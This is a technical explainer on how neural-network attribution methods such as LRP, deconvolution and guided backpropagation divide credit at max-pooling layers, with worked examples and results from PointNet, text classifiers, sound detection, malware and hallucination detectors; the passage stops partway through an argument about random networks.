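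This smoothness depends on building the max out of ReLUs. In a network with a real max node, LRP with winner-take-all would jump just as gradient times input does, even though the two networks compute the same function. To restore continuity in pooling layers, Montavon and colleagues recommend sharing credit in proportion to the activations. They also advise people training a network with LRP in mind to prefer sum-pooling or average-pooling.

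Their second test uses a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. They moved a digit from left to right across the input and tracked the network's score for the class "2". At each position they computed the credits with the same three methods and summed them within each quarter of the image. The score changed relatively little, but the credits from squared gradients and gradient times input varied strongly. Only deep Taylor LRP gave reasonably continuous credits.

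The test supports the claim that deep Taylor LRP is smoother overall. It can't show how much of the other methods' variation came from max-pooling, because ReLUs also make gradients jump. Some of the variation was also appropriate, since credit should move with a digit as it crosses the image. And because the test adds up credits over quarters of the image, it hides jumps between neighbouring pixels, the kind a small pool produces.

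### Sparse routes and grid patterns

Even when no value is close to a tie, winner-take-all leaves most positions without credit. A 2 × 2 pool passes its credit to one position out of four. Many image networks, including VGG11, have five such layers, with pools that don't overlap. If there were nothing else in the network, credit from one position at the top would reach one position out of 4⁵ = 1,024 in the same channel at the bottom. (A channel is the activation map of one filter.)

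The convolutions between the pooling layers spread the credit out again. An activation from a 3 × 3 filter depends on nine positions in every channel of the layer below, so its credit can go to all of them. Different channels also have different winners. Most pixels can therefore receive some credit, but the amount depends partly on where the winners are.

Breaking ties by first index can produce a regular grid of credit in a flat region. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter with equal weights is applied to a uniform area of the image, followed by a 2 × 2 pool. All four activations in each pool tie, and the top-left one always wins, so the winners lie on every second row and every second column. A pixel directly beneath a winner lies only in that winner's window, a pixel halfway between two winners lies in two windows, and a pixel in the middle of four winners lies in four. If each winner divides its credit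 equally over its window, neighbouring pixels receive credit in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 4, even though they are identical. If the tied activations shared the credit equally instead, every pixel would receive 2.25 on the same scale.

This calculation assumes an idealized filter, so it shows how a grid can arise but not how visible it is in real heatmaps. Texture in real images moves the winners around, which would give irregular speckle instead of a grid. Montavon and colleagues report unsightly patterns in some LRP heatmaps, but they attribute these to noisy filters and large steps between filter positions in the first layer.

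Their remedy should also help with pooling grids. They shift the image by a few pixels in various directions, compute a heatmap for each version, shift the heatmaps back and average them. In the flat region, four versions are enough, shifted by 0 or 1 pixel horizontally and vertically. Each pixel then takes each of the four places in the grid once, so its average is (1 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.25. Each version needs one forward and one backward pass.

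Sending credit through a single input also affects training. McFee and colleagues train networks to detect sounds in recordings labelled with the sounds they contain but not when those sounds occur. With a max over time, only the highest-scoring moment influences the update. Early in training the scores are essentially random, so this moment is random too. McFee and colleagues describe max-pooling as sensitive to the starting weights and generally unstable, and they replace it with a weighted average that favours high scores but lets every moment contribute.

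### Whether the jump is a mistake

One can defend the jump as an accurate account of what the network did. With inputs of 5 and 4.99, the max operation passed the value from the first position to the next layer. After the swap, it passed the value from the second. A heatmap that gave both positions similar credit would not show this change.

The defence succeeds if credit is meant to measure how the output responds to small changes in each input. When the two inputs swap order, the output stops responding to small changes in one and starts responding to small changes in the other. Credits that vary continuously cannot match these slopes everywhere, so a method designed to report slopes must produce credits that jump.

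Giving all the credit to the largest input is harder to justify if the question is how to divide the output. Between two almost identical video frames, a small change can reverse which of two positions has the larger value, making the credit jump from one to the other. Someone who compares the heatmaps will probably read the jump as a sign that the network found different evidence in the second frame, although the evidence at both positions may have barely changed. The heatmap correctly shows which position the max selected, but it misleads the reader about how much the evidence changed.

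Continuity alone doesn't make an explanation good. A rule that always divides the output equally among the inputs is continuous, but in a pool of 5 and 0 it would give half the credit to the 0. Montavon and colleagues therefore treat continuity as one desirable property among others. They also test whether removing the inputs with the most credit lowers the output quickly.

Giving all the credit to one input is harder to defend in an exact tie, because equal values give no reason to prefer one input over another. Consider a pool that contains 4.999 and 5, in that order. At 32 bits, the second input is the maximum and receives all the credit. At 16 bits, both values are stored as 5, and the first-index convention gives all the credit to the first. The pool outputs 5 in both cases, so the credit moves only because of the number format and the order of the inputs.

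## Runners-up and redundant evidence

Winner-take-all can overstate the winner's importance even when the winner has a clear lead. In the pool of 5, 4 and 0, the rule gives the 5 a credit of 5. But replacing the 5 with a 0 lowers the output by only 1, because the runner-up, 4, becomes the new maximum. The winner's removal effect is therefore a fifth of its credit.

### Why removal effects do not add up

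An obvious alternative is to use the removal effects as credits. The table gives the pool's output with some of its inputs set to zero.

| Inputs replaced by 0 | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| the 5 | 4 | 1 |
| the 4 | 5 | 0 |
| the 5 and the 4 | 0 | 5 |

Replacing the third input changes nothing, since it is already 0. The effects of removing each input on its own are therefore 1, 0 and 0. They add up to 1, but the output is 5, so 4 is not credited to any input, which violates conservation.

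The same happens in any pool of non-negative inputs. If $x_{(1)}$ is the largest input and $x_{(2)}$ the second largest, then

$$\text{removal effect of the winner} = x_{(1)} - x_{(2)},$$

and every other removal effect is 0. The total is just the winner's lead. In a pool of 5 and 5, there is no lead and the total is 0. For example, if a photograph shows two identical dogs, covering either one leaves the maximum of a dog-detecting feature unchanged. Single removals would suggest that neither dog matters, even though covering both would remove the evidence completely.

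The missing 4 is redundant evidence, meaning that either input could supply it alone. You can recover it by removing the inputs one after another without putting them back. Removing the 5 first lowers the output by 1, and then removing the 4 lowers it by another 4. In the opposite order, removing the 4 changes nothing, and then removing the 5 lowers the output by 5. Both orders account for the whole output but divide it differently between the inputs, so the Shapley value averages over all orders.

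How much this matters in a real network depends on how strong the runners-up are. Networks that end in one max over the whole input are good for studying this, because all parts of the input compete in the same pools.

### Deleting points from PointNet

PointNet's critical points are those that supply at least one of its *K* maxima. Under winner-take-all, only these points can receive credit from the max-pooling layer.

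Qi and colleagues prove that at most *K* points are critical, but their standard network has *K* = 1,024 and receives 1,024 points, so the theorem would allow every point to be critical. In practice the critical points are sparse and roughly trace the object's skeleton. Qi and colleagues also compute an upper-bound shape, which contains every position where an extra point would exceed none of the current maxima, so adding points there leaves the output unchanged.

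Deleting critical points can change the output, but the predicted class often stays the same. Qi and colleagues found that accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points when a random half of the points were missing. That half includes, on average, half of the critical points, so many of them must have been missing. Either the runners-up supplied similar values or the later layers were insensitive to the difference, but we can't determine which from accuracy alone.

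Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, object that the critical set doesn't rank the points within it. They define a point's contribution as the increase in the network's classification loss (a measure of its error) when the point is missing. This is a removal effect, measured on the loss instead of the output. Because computing it for every combination of points would take too long, they approximate deletion by moving a point towards the centre of the shape, where it should carry little information. Their score for point *i* is

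$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{2},$$

where *L* is the loss and $r_i$ the point's distance from the centre. To check the approximation, they deleted 100 points in one copy of a shape and moved the same points to the centre in another. PointNet assigned both copies to the same class in more than 95% of cases.

They compared this score with several strategies based on the critical set. The most effective of these counts how many maxima each point supplies, deletes the points with the highest counts, and repeats with the new critical set. The count amounts to winner-take-all with one unit of credit for every feature. The table shows PointNet's accuracy after deleting 200 of the 1,024 points, on handwritten digits converted to point clouds (3D-MNIST) and on models of 40 kinds of object (ModelNet40).

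| Points deleted | 3D-MNIST | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.8% | 87.7% |
| Most maxima supplied | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| Highest loss-based score | 49.2% | 44.3% |

Critical points matter more than random ones, but the number of maxima a point supplies is a poor measure of its importance. One reason is that the count treats every feature as equally important and as evidence for the class. Unlike the count, the loss-based score can be negative, and deleting the points with the lowest scores raised accuracy on ModelNet40 to 91.4%. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the loss-based score uses the correct class and the count does not.

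The better score also gives runners-up no credit. It is a gradient, so a point that wins no max gets a score of 0. (PointNet also contains small networks that align the shape, with their own max-pooling, and a point can receive gradient by winning there.) Recomputing the scores after deleting points exposes the runners-up. Zheng and colleagues delete five points, recompute all the scores and delete five more, because scores computed only once ignore how the points depend on each other. More rounds lowered accuracy further, as one would expect if points that first received no credit won maxes once the earlier winners were deleted, although the weights of the surviving points also change between rounds.

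Later work has used critical points to compare training methods. *Self-Supervised Learning with Multi-View Rendering for 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (2022) reports that its method yields critical points that follow the object's skeleton more faithfully than two alternatives, and a thicker upper-bound shape, which it gives as a reason to expect more robustness to moved points. But the upper-bound shape shows where extra points would make no difference, not how well the runners-up would replace a missing winner.

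### Winning word groups in text

Kim's sentence classifier keeps each filter's highest value across groups of neighbouring words, even if no group fits the filter well. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) studied the groups that produce these maxima in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. One filter in their model for electronics reviews responds most strongly to "poorly designed junk", with a value of 7.31. In an enthusiastic review, the same filter still returns the value of whichever three neighbouring words fit best.

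Jacovi and colleagues call such winners accidental, and winners with high values deliberate. To separate the two, they first assign each filter to the class for which it has the largest weight. They then look for a threshold *t* at which the filter's value becomes informative. The purity of a threshold is

$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{\text{texts with value} \ge t \text{ for which the network predicts the filter's class}}{\text{texts with value} \ge t}.$$

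They chose the lowest threshold with a purity of about 0.75 and replaced every pooled value below it with 0. On movie reviews, this discarded about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Discarding 99.99% of one filter's values did not reduce accuracy.

This test removes more than deleting the winning words would, because setting the pooled value to 0 also stops the runner-up from replacing the winner. So it is good evidence that many winners carry little information, and that an explanation listing every winning word group will include many irrelevant ones. It is weaker evidence against winner-take-all combined with LRP, because a filter with a low value usually receives little credit to pass on, so its accidental winner receives little too. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual scores change, particularly if other filters respond to the same evidence.

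*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) used a network based on Kim's but kept each filter's *n*th-highest value instead of the highest. Performance varied with *n* in no consistent way on any dataset, and the paper concludes that the size of a value has no apparent correlation with its importance. That conclusion is probably too strong. If a network is trained with the second-highest values, it can adapt to them, so we could not judge from its performance how much those values matter in a network trained with the highest.

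### Bags and their strongest items

In some tasks, the training labels themselves depend only on the strongest evidence. Multiple-instance learning is a way to train a model when each label applies to a group of items, called a bag, and nobody has labelled the items (instances) individually. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative if none are. The natural model gives every instance a probability and takes the maximum:

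$$P(\text{bag}) = \max_{x \in \text{bag}} p(x).$$

Suppose a recording has three segments, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of containing a siren. The recording's probability is the max, 0.9. Without the first segment it would be 0.8, which still counts as a siren if the cutoff is 0.5. The max suits this task because a recording with one siren and a recording with five have the same label, but it doesn't measure how much of the recording contains sirens.

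McFee and colleagues measured how this affects the other instances in sound detection. They trained networks on synthetic ten-second recordings of city sounds and tested them on both whole recordings and one-second segments. With max-pooling over time, precision (the share of detections that are correct) was 77% in both tests, but recall (the share of actual sounds that the network detects) fell from 72% on whole recordings to 33% on segments.

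Some of that loss has other causes, since a network trained with the exact times of the sounds still had a segment recall of only 46%. In a second dataset, of traffic sounds, events typically filled at least 40% of the recording, and segment recall with max-pooling was just 16%. Average-pooling reached 69% there, but with many more false detections. Because only the highest-scoring moment influences each training update, the network can learn to recognise the easiest part of a sound and ignore the rest. A heatmap of such a network would omit the evidence that the network never learned to use, whichever rule was used to divide credit.

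Malware detection makes deliberate use of this insensitivity. Attackers can hide a malicious app from many detectors by adding harmless code that outweighs the suspicious parts. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, represent an Android app as a bag of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Their detector turns each string into 200 numbers, takes the maximum of each number over all strings, and adds the maxima up with non-negative weights. They call the string that supplies a maximum its witness. If $r_j$ is the current maximum of number *j*, $w_j$ its weight and $a_j$ the largest value among the added strings, the additions change the score by

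$$\Delta = \sum_j w_j \max(0,\; a_j - r_j).$$

Adding an input reverses the effect of removing it. With a single number and a weight of 1, adding a 5 to a pool that contains 4 and 0 raises the score by 1, and removing the 5 lowers it by the same amount.

The formula can't give a negative value, so additions never lower the score, and none of the five attack methods in the study evaded the detector. Herzog and colleagues also report that, of 7,694 candidate pieces of code, a median of 67% exceeded no witness and therefore left the score unchanged. This protection requires non-negative weights as well as max-pooling. Without that restriction, the strongest attack succeeded against 96.5% of the malware that the detector had caught. However, the restriction lowers the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 48.1 to 38.4 out of 100, because harmless features can no longer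 count as evidence that an app is safe.

The same design means an explanation doesn't show readers how much malicious evidence there is. An app with ten suspicious strings can have the same score as an app with one, if the same string is the witness everywhere. Deleting that string might then clear the app with one suspicious string but barely change the score of the app with ten. The experiments only cover adding features, and Herzog and colleagues describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

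*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) applies the same idea to hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. The bag is a model's response, and the instances are its tokens (words or pieces of words). The detector computes 256 features from the language model's internal state at each token, takes the maximum of each feature over the response and combines the maxima in a weighted sum. Max-pooling separated false responses from correct ones better than average-pooling did in all 12 combinations of three language models and four sets of short questions.

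Their explanation is that an error may occupy only a few tokens, so averaging dilutes it. A feature that is 5 at one token and 0 at 99 others has a maximum of 5 but an average of 0.05. They assume that a feature is 0 at every uninformative token. If just one token is informative, the runner-up is 0, so the credit winner-take-all gives the winner equals the effect of removing it. Winner-take-all overstates that effect when several tokens carry the same evidence, as they might in a long answer that repeats an error.

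Long answers also leave many tokens without credit. In one test, responses averaged 983 tokens. With 256 features, at least 727 tokens in a response of that length win nothing, barring ties, whether or not they belong to a false claim. The training labels only indicate whether a response contains a hallucination, not where, and Fujikawa and Sato leave locating individual errors to future work. A winning token may therefore be a reasonable place to start looking for an error, but a lack of credit doesn't show that a token is correct.

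### Which input set the value

Defenders of winner-take-all can reply that the rule describes which input set the value. On this view, the removal effect of 1 is also correct, but it describes what would have happened without the winner, which the rule does not try to capture.

The reply is sound when the goal is to identify the winner. An analyst who wants to know which string triggered a malware alarm should look at the witness, even if another string would have triggered it too. But winner-take-all also assigns the winner an amount, which isn't needed to identify it. The winner receives 5 in both the pool of 5, 4 and 0 and a pool of 5, 0 and 0, although removing it lowers the output by 1 in the first and by 5 in the second. When a heatmap adds up these amounts over many pools and ranks the pixels by their totals, most readers will take a high rank to mean that the prediction depended on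 that pixel.

The distinction in the title of *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020), a paper on text classifiers, is also useful for max pooling. Suppose the network signals a detection whenever the pool's output exceeds 3. The 5 is sufficient for a detection, because the output can't fall below 5 whatever the other inputs are. It isn't necessary, because the 4 would be enough without it. The 4 is also sufficient, yet winner-take-all gives it the same credit as the 0, which could never cause a detection.

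## How deconvolution and guided backpropagation pass through a max

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are visualization methods that work back from a chosen neuron to the pixels, and both can produce much sharper pictures than the gradient does. Like the gradient, they give all the credit at a max-pooling node to the largest input and none to the others. They differ from the gradient in how they handle the ReLU.

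### Deconvolution step by step

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation deep inside a network. Each convolutional layer in their networks applies a set of filters at regularly spaced positions, followed by a ReLU and, in some layers, max-pooling.

To trace an activation back to the pixels, they attach a second network, the deconvnet, which runs this chain in reverse. Deconvnets began as a method for learning features without labels, but here the deconvnet learns nothing and reuses the filters of the trained network. The procedure has six steps:

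1. Run the image through the network and record the position of the winner in every pool. These recorded positions are the switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros everywhere else in the pool.
4. Rectify: set every negative value to zero.
5. Filter: pass the result through transposed versions of the layer's filters.
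6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

Unpooling is necessary because max-pooling has no inverse. An output of 5 could have come from a pool of 5, 4 and 0 or from a pool of 0, 1 and 5. The switch records where the 5 was but not what the other values were, so for the first pool unpooling returns 5, 0 and 0. Zeiler and Fergus call this an approximate inverse. Winner-take-all would assign the same three numbers as credits.

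Pools can overlap. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus mainly examined, each pool covers 3 × 3 positions and the next pool starts two positions further on, so one position can win in several pools. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, give a formula that covers this case. Let *s*(*u*) be the position of the winner in pool *u*, and $g_u$ the signal (the number carried by the backward pass) that arrives at that pool. Then position *v* receives

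$$g'_v = \sum_{u \,:\, s(u)=v} g_u .$$

Suppose a row holds the values 1, 2, 5, 3 and 4, and one max pool covers the first three while another covers the last three. The 5 is the maximum of both pools. If backward signals of 2 and 3 arrive at the two pools, the position holding the 5 receives 2 + 3 = 5 and the other four positions receive nothing.

Deconvolution rectifies the signal because activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either. This makes sense for rebuilding the activations of the layer below, but it gives no reason to think that negative signals are unimportant to the neuron at the top.

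For the filtering step, suppose a filter has the weights 1, 2 and −1. In the forward pass, it multiplies three neighbouring inputs by these weights and adds the products. The transposed filter multiplies a single signal by each weight and sends the results to the same three positions, so a signal of 4 becomes 4, 8 and −4. It adds the results where windows overlap.

Applying the transposed filter does not undo the forward step. Inputs of 1, 1 and 1 give an output of 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, which the transposed filter turns into 2, 4 and −2. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021), which applies the method to classifiers of brain recordings, therefore calls the name "deconvolution" a misnomer. The operation guarantees only that the result has the same dimensions as the input.

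Zeiler and Fergus say the final picture resembles a small piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by their contribution to the activation. The image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed grass in the background of all of them. This suggested that the feature responds to grass and not to the objects in the foreground.

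### Why the max is treated as in the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compared the deconvnet with the gradient one operation at a time.

| Operation | Gradient | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | spreads the signal with the transposed filter | the same |
| Max-pooling | sends the whole signal to the winner | the same |
| ReLU | blocks the signal if the forward value was not positive | blocks the signal if the signal itself is not positive |

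A max has a slope of 1 for its largest input and 0 for the others, so its gradient depends only on the position of the largest input, which is what the switch records. Recording the switch is therefore equivalent to calculating the gradient of the max.

The ReLU rules do differ. Let *x* be the value that entered the ReLU in the forward pass, *g* the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass, and *g*′ the signal that continues downwards. The gradient's rule is

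$$g' = g\cdot \mathbf 1[x>0],$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The deconvnet's rule is

$$g' = g\cdot \mathbf 1[g>0] = \max(0,\,g).$$

In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) distinguish the gradient from the deconvnet by the information each uses to decide what to block. The gradient uses the activations from the forward pass, which depend on the image. The deconvnet uses only the signal from the higher layers, which indicates whether a unit helped or hindered the neuron under study.

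Two smaller differences don't affect the comparison much. The deconvnet starts from the activation, say 5, whereas a gradient calculation starts from 1. Unpooling, rectifying and filtering all preserve proportions, so starting from 5 only makes every value in the picture five times as large. Some older networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale each activation according to its neighbours. The deconvnet passes signals through these layers unchanged, while the gradient takes the rescaling into account. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried both approaches and found that the choice had little effect on the pictures.

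Deconvolution therefore divides a max the same way the gradient does. In the pool of 5, 4 and 0, both methods turn an incoming signal of 1 into 1, 0 and 0, so the 4 gets nothing.

The deconvnet also jumps at near-ties in max pooling. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that its ReLU rule is continuous, because max(0, *g*) changes gradually with the backward signal *g*, whereas the gradient's rule switches abruptly when the ReLU's input *x* crosses zero. They suggest that this helps the deconvnet capture larger structures, such as a whole object. But the pooling layers are still discontinuous. When inputs of 5 and 4.99 trade places, the switch changes and the whole signal goes to the other input.

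A ReLU is also a max, taken over *x* and 0, and the deconvnet departs from winner-take-all here because it sends a positive signal on to *x* even if 0 won. Its rule depends only on the sign of the signal and ignores the values of *x* and 0, so it doesn't determine how to share credit between 5 and 4 in a max pool.

### A network without switches

The deconvnet uses the same filters for every image, and its ReLU rule ignores the forward pass, so the switches are the only information about the image that enters during the backward pass. A network without max-pooling has no switches, so the deconvnet produces the same picture of a given neuron for every image, apart from overall brightness. Samek and colleagues describe such pictures as showing average salient features instead of explaining an individual image.

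Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network of this kind. They wanted to know which parts of an image network are necessary, and suspected that max-pooling helps mainly by making the activation maps smaller, so that later filters cover more of the image. A convolution can also shrink the maps. With a stride of 2, it moves two positions at a time and so halves the map's width and height.

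They tested this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with three base networks, A, B and C, each with two max-pooling layers. They trained three variants of each. The first removed the pooling layers and increased the stride of the convolutions before them. The second, the all-convolutional network, replaced each pooling layer with a new convolution of stride 2. The added weights could improve accuracy by themselves, so the third variant, a control, added a convolution of the same size but kept the max-pooling. The table shows the test errors.

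| Network | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network with max-pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| Pooling removed, stride increased | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| Pooling replaced by convolution | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |
| Max-pooling kept, convolution added | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |

The all-convolutional networks and the controls both have lower errors than the base networks, so the added layers probably account for most of the improvement. The all-convolutional networks' errors are within a quarter of a percentage point of the controls' in every case. This is good evidence that networks for small images can do without max-pooling, but not that max-pooling is harmful.

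Springenberg and colleagues also trained a larger all-convolutional network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's error was 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for a well-known earlier network that had six times as many weights. The two networks differ in many other ways, and Springenberg and colleagues treat the result as a proof of concept.

Replacing max-pooling with strided convolution also makes credit easier to divide. A strided convolution is a weighted sum, so its value before the ReLU can be split into the terms of that sum. The ReLUs are then the only max operations left.

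The deconvnet, however, worked only in the lower layers of this network. In the first three layers, it produced clear patterns for each filter without any input image. In higher layers, it failed to produce sharp, recognizable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explain that high-level neurons respond to a variety of patterns. If a neuron responds to dogs in many poses, for example, no single picture can represent them all, so the method needs information from the specific image being explained. In a network with max pooling, the switches would supply that information.

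### The guided rule

The gradient does depend on the image, even without switches, because its ReLU rule uses the forward values. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined the two rules. In guided backpropagation, a signal passes through a ReLU only if the forward value and the signal are both positive:

$$g' = g\cdot \mathbf 1[x>0]\cdot \mathbf 1[g>0].$$

"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" calls the method guided backpropagation because it adds guidance from higher layers to ordinary backpropagation. This guidance blocks units that would lower the activation of the chosen neuron. The forward condition blocks units that were inactive for this image, and according to the paper, the pattern of active ReLUs takes the place of the missing switches. If the network does have max-pooling, guided backpropagation uses the switches in the same way as deconvolution and ordinary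 backpropagation.

To compare the methods with and without switches, they replaced the strides in the trained ImageNet network with 2 × 2 max-pooling, then used all three methods to visualize the strongest activations in the highest layers. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, and its pictures were much clearer than those from the other two methods. The deconvnet failed completely without switches.

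The deconvnet still performed worse than guided backpropagation when it used switches, but this comparison put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. The network had learned its weights without max-pooling, and the switches came from max-pooling added after training. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the comparison on Caffenet, which was trained with max-pooling, where guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

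They judged all this by eye, from a small number of images. That is enough to show that the deconvnet depends on switches, since it clearly failed without them and this failure follows from the rules. Dosovitskiy (2016), who had taken part in the experiment, cites it in *Inverting Visual Representations* as evidence that the positions of the maxima are crucial to deconvolution. But looking at a few images doesn't establish whether the cleaner pictures are better explanations, a question that *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) later examined.

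Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the effects of pooling and ReLU more systematically. Their backward pass either uses the switches or puts each signal in the centre of its pool. At each ReLU, it applies the gradient's condition, *x* > 0, the deconvnet's condition, *g* > 0, both, or neither. This gives eight methods. Those that use switches include the gradient, deconvolution and a combination of the two that Mahendran and Vedaldi call DeSaliNet. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) identifies this combination as a reinvention of guided backpropagation.

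They applied all eight to a photograph of a trilobite. Its edges appeared only if the method blocked negative signals. Using the switches made the pictures slightly clearer than using the centres of the pools. The guided rule without switches arguably gave a crisper picture than the deconvnet with them. This is a single image, but Springenberg and colleagues also saw that, under the guided rule, the choice of position within a pool has only a small effect on how the picture looks.

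The pattern of active ReLUs can replace the switches well enough to give a sharp picture, but it does not contain all the same information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained networks to reconstruct an image from another network's output plus the switches, the ReLU pattern, or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the ReLU pattern alone, and with both it was 15% lower than with the switches alone.

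Results can also depend on where in the network one applies the modified rules. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried two versions each of deconvolution and guided backpropagation, one with the modified rule at every ReLU and one with it only at ReLUs in convolutional layers. Anyone reporting a guided backpropagation heatmap should therefore say which version they used.

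### The three rules on one example

In this example, a layer applies a ReLU and then takes the maximum over pools of two. The values before the ReLU are (−1, 3), (−2, −1) and (2, 1). In the backward pass, signals of −2, 1 and 4 arrive at the three pools.

| | First pool | Second pool | Third pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the ReLU | (−1, 3) | (−2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Value after the ReLU | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
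| Maximum | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Signal from above | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Signal after unpooling | (0, −2) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Gradient | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Deconvolution | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |

The unpooling row is the same for all three methods. The signal goes to the 3 in the first pool and to the 2 in the third. The second pool contains two zeros after the ReLU, so the signal goes to the first one under the first-index convention. The methods differ only when these signals reach the ReLU.

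In the first pool, the forward value is 3 and the signal is −2. The gradient passes the signal on, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation block it because it is negative. In the second pool, the forward value is −2 and the signal is 1. The gradient and guided backpropagation block the signal because the forward value is negative, but deconvolution lets it through. In the third pool, both numbers are positive, so every method passes the signal of 4 to the winner and nothing to the runner-up, whose value is 1.

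The second pool also shows that ties at zero, which are mostly harmless for the gradient, can affect deconvolution. Deconvolution's ReLU rule doesn't use the forward value, so the convention for ties determines where the signal goes. An equal split would give (½, ½) instead of (1, 0).

The order of the ReLU and the max also affects deconvolution. If the network took the maximum before applying the ReLU, its outputs would still be 3, 0 and 2. But −1 would be the sole maximum in the second pool, so deconvolution would give (0, 1) there. The gradient and guided backpropagation results would not change. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore produce different deconvolution pictures.

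### Signals that are not shares of the output

To compare these signals with credit, suppose the three maxima feed a weighted sum with weights −2, 1 and 4. The gradient of the sum then delivers exactly the signals in the example, and the output is

$$(-2)\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 0 + 4\cdot 2 = 2.$$

Gradient times input gives the 3 a credit of −6 and the 2 a credit of 8, which add up to 2. (The unmultiplied gradients, −2 and 4, also add up to 2, but only by coincidence.) The deconvolution signals add up to 5 and the guided signals to 4. Multiplying the guided signals by the inputs doesn't help, because the total becomes 8, all of it credited to the 2.

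Rescaling the guided credit can't fix this either. Dividing it by 4 would bring the total to 2, but the 3 would still receive no credit, even though replacing the 3 with 0 would raise the output from 2 to 8.

The filtering step also breaks conservation, as blocking negative signals does. In an example from Landecker and colleagues, a weighted sum has weights of 2 and 2, inputs of 3 and −1, and an output of 4. A deconvnet that starts from the activation of 4 sends 4 · 2 = 8 to each input, or 16 in total, whereas the terms of the sum are 6 and −2. LRP avoids the problem by dividing each input's term by the sum of all the terms, so the fractions add up to 1.

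Samek and colleagues argue that because deconvolution discards negative evidence and doesn't normalize the signals in each layer, a few large signals may largely determine the final heatmap, and no formula relates the heatmap's values to the network's output. Guided backpropagation also discards negative evidence and doesn't normalize the signals. Accordingly, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list neither method as satisfying completeness, the counterpart of conservation for the whole network.

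The plain gradient doesn't satisfy completeness either, but it does measure response. Once a method changes the ReLU rule, its signals are no longer slopes. Springenberg and colleagues describe both deconvolution and guided backpropagation as computing an "imputed" version of the gradient instead of the true one. So these signals don't directly measure response or removal, and they don't divide the output among the inputs. Both methods were designed instead to show which patterns excite a neuron, and for that purpose it may be reasonable to leave out whatever inhibits it.

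The omission matters when someone reads the picture as an account of everything that influenced the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) warns that both methods can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example in which this happens for every possible input:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

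If $x_1$ is 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 lowers the output steadily from 2 to 0. Because $x_2$ enters the sum with a minus sign, any signal sent back toward it is negative when it reaches the inner ReLU. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both set it to zero there, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 0 over this whole range, even though it changes the output.

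## What deconvolution and guided backpropagation images reveal

A method could produce a sharp picture of a cat's face just by redrawing the edges of the photograph, whatever the network's output, so the picture alone doesn't show that the network recognized the cat by its face. One way to tell is to start the backward pass from the output for an unrelated class. If the original picture explains why the score for "tabby" is high, the new picture should be different.

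In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel compared pictures for different classes on the image network VGG-16. The gradient's noisy pictures changed greatly from class to class, but those from deconvolution and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the pictures for two random classes was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. They concluded that deconvolution and guided backpropagation partly recover the input image and are in principle unrelated to the network's decision.

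### Why a random network redraws its input

The argument begins with a network that has learned nothing. It has one layer of *N* filters, a ReLU and a weighted sum for each class, and all its weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*. The score for class *k* is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} v_{ij}\,\max(0,\; w_i\cdot y_j).$$

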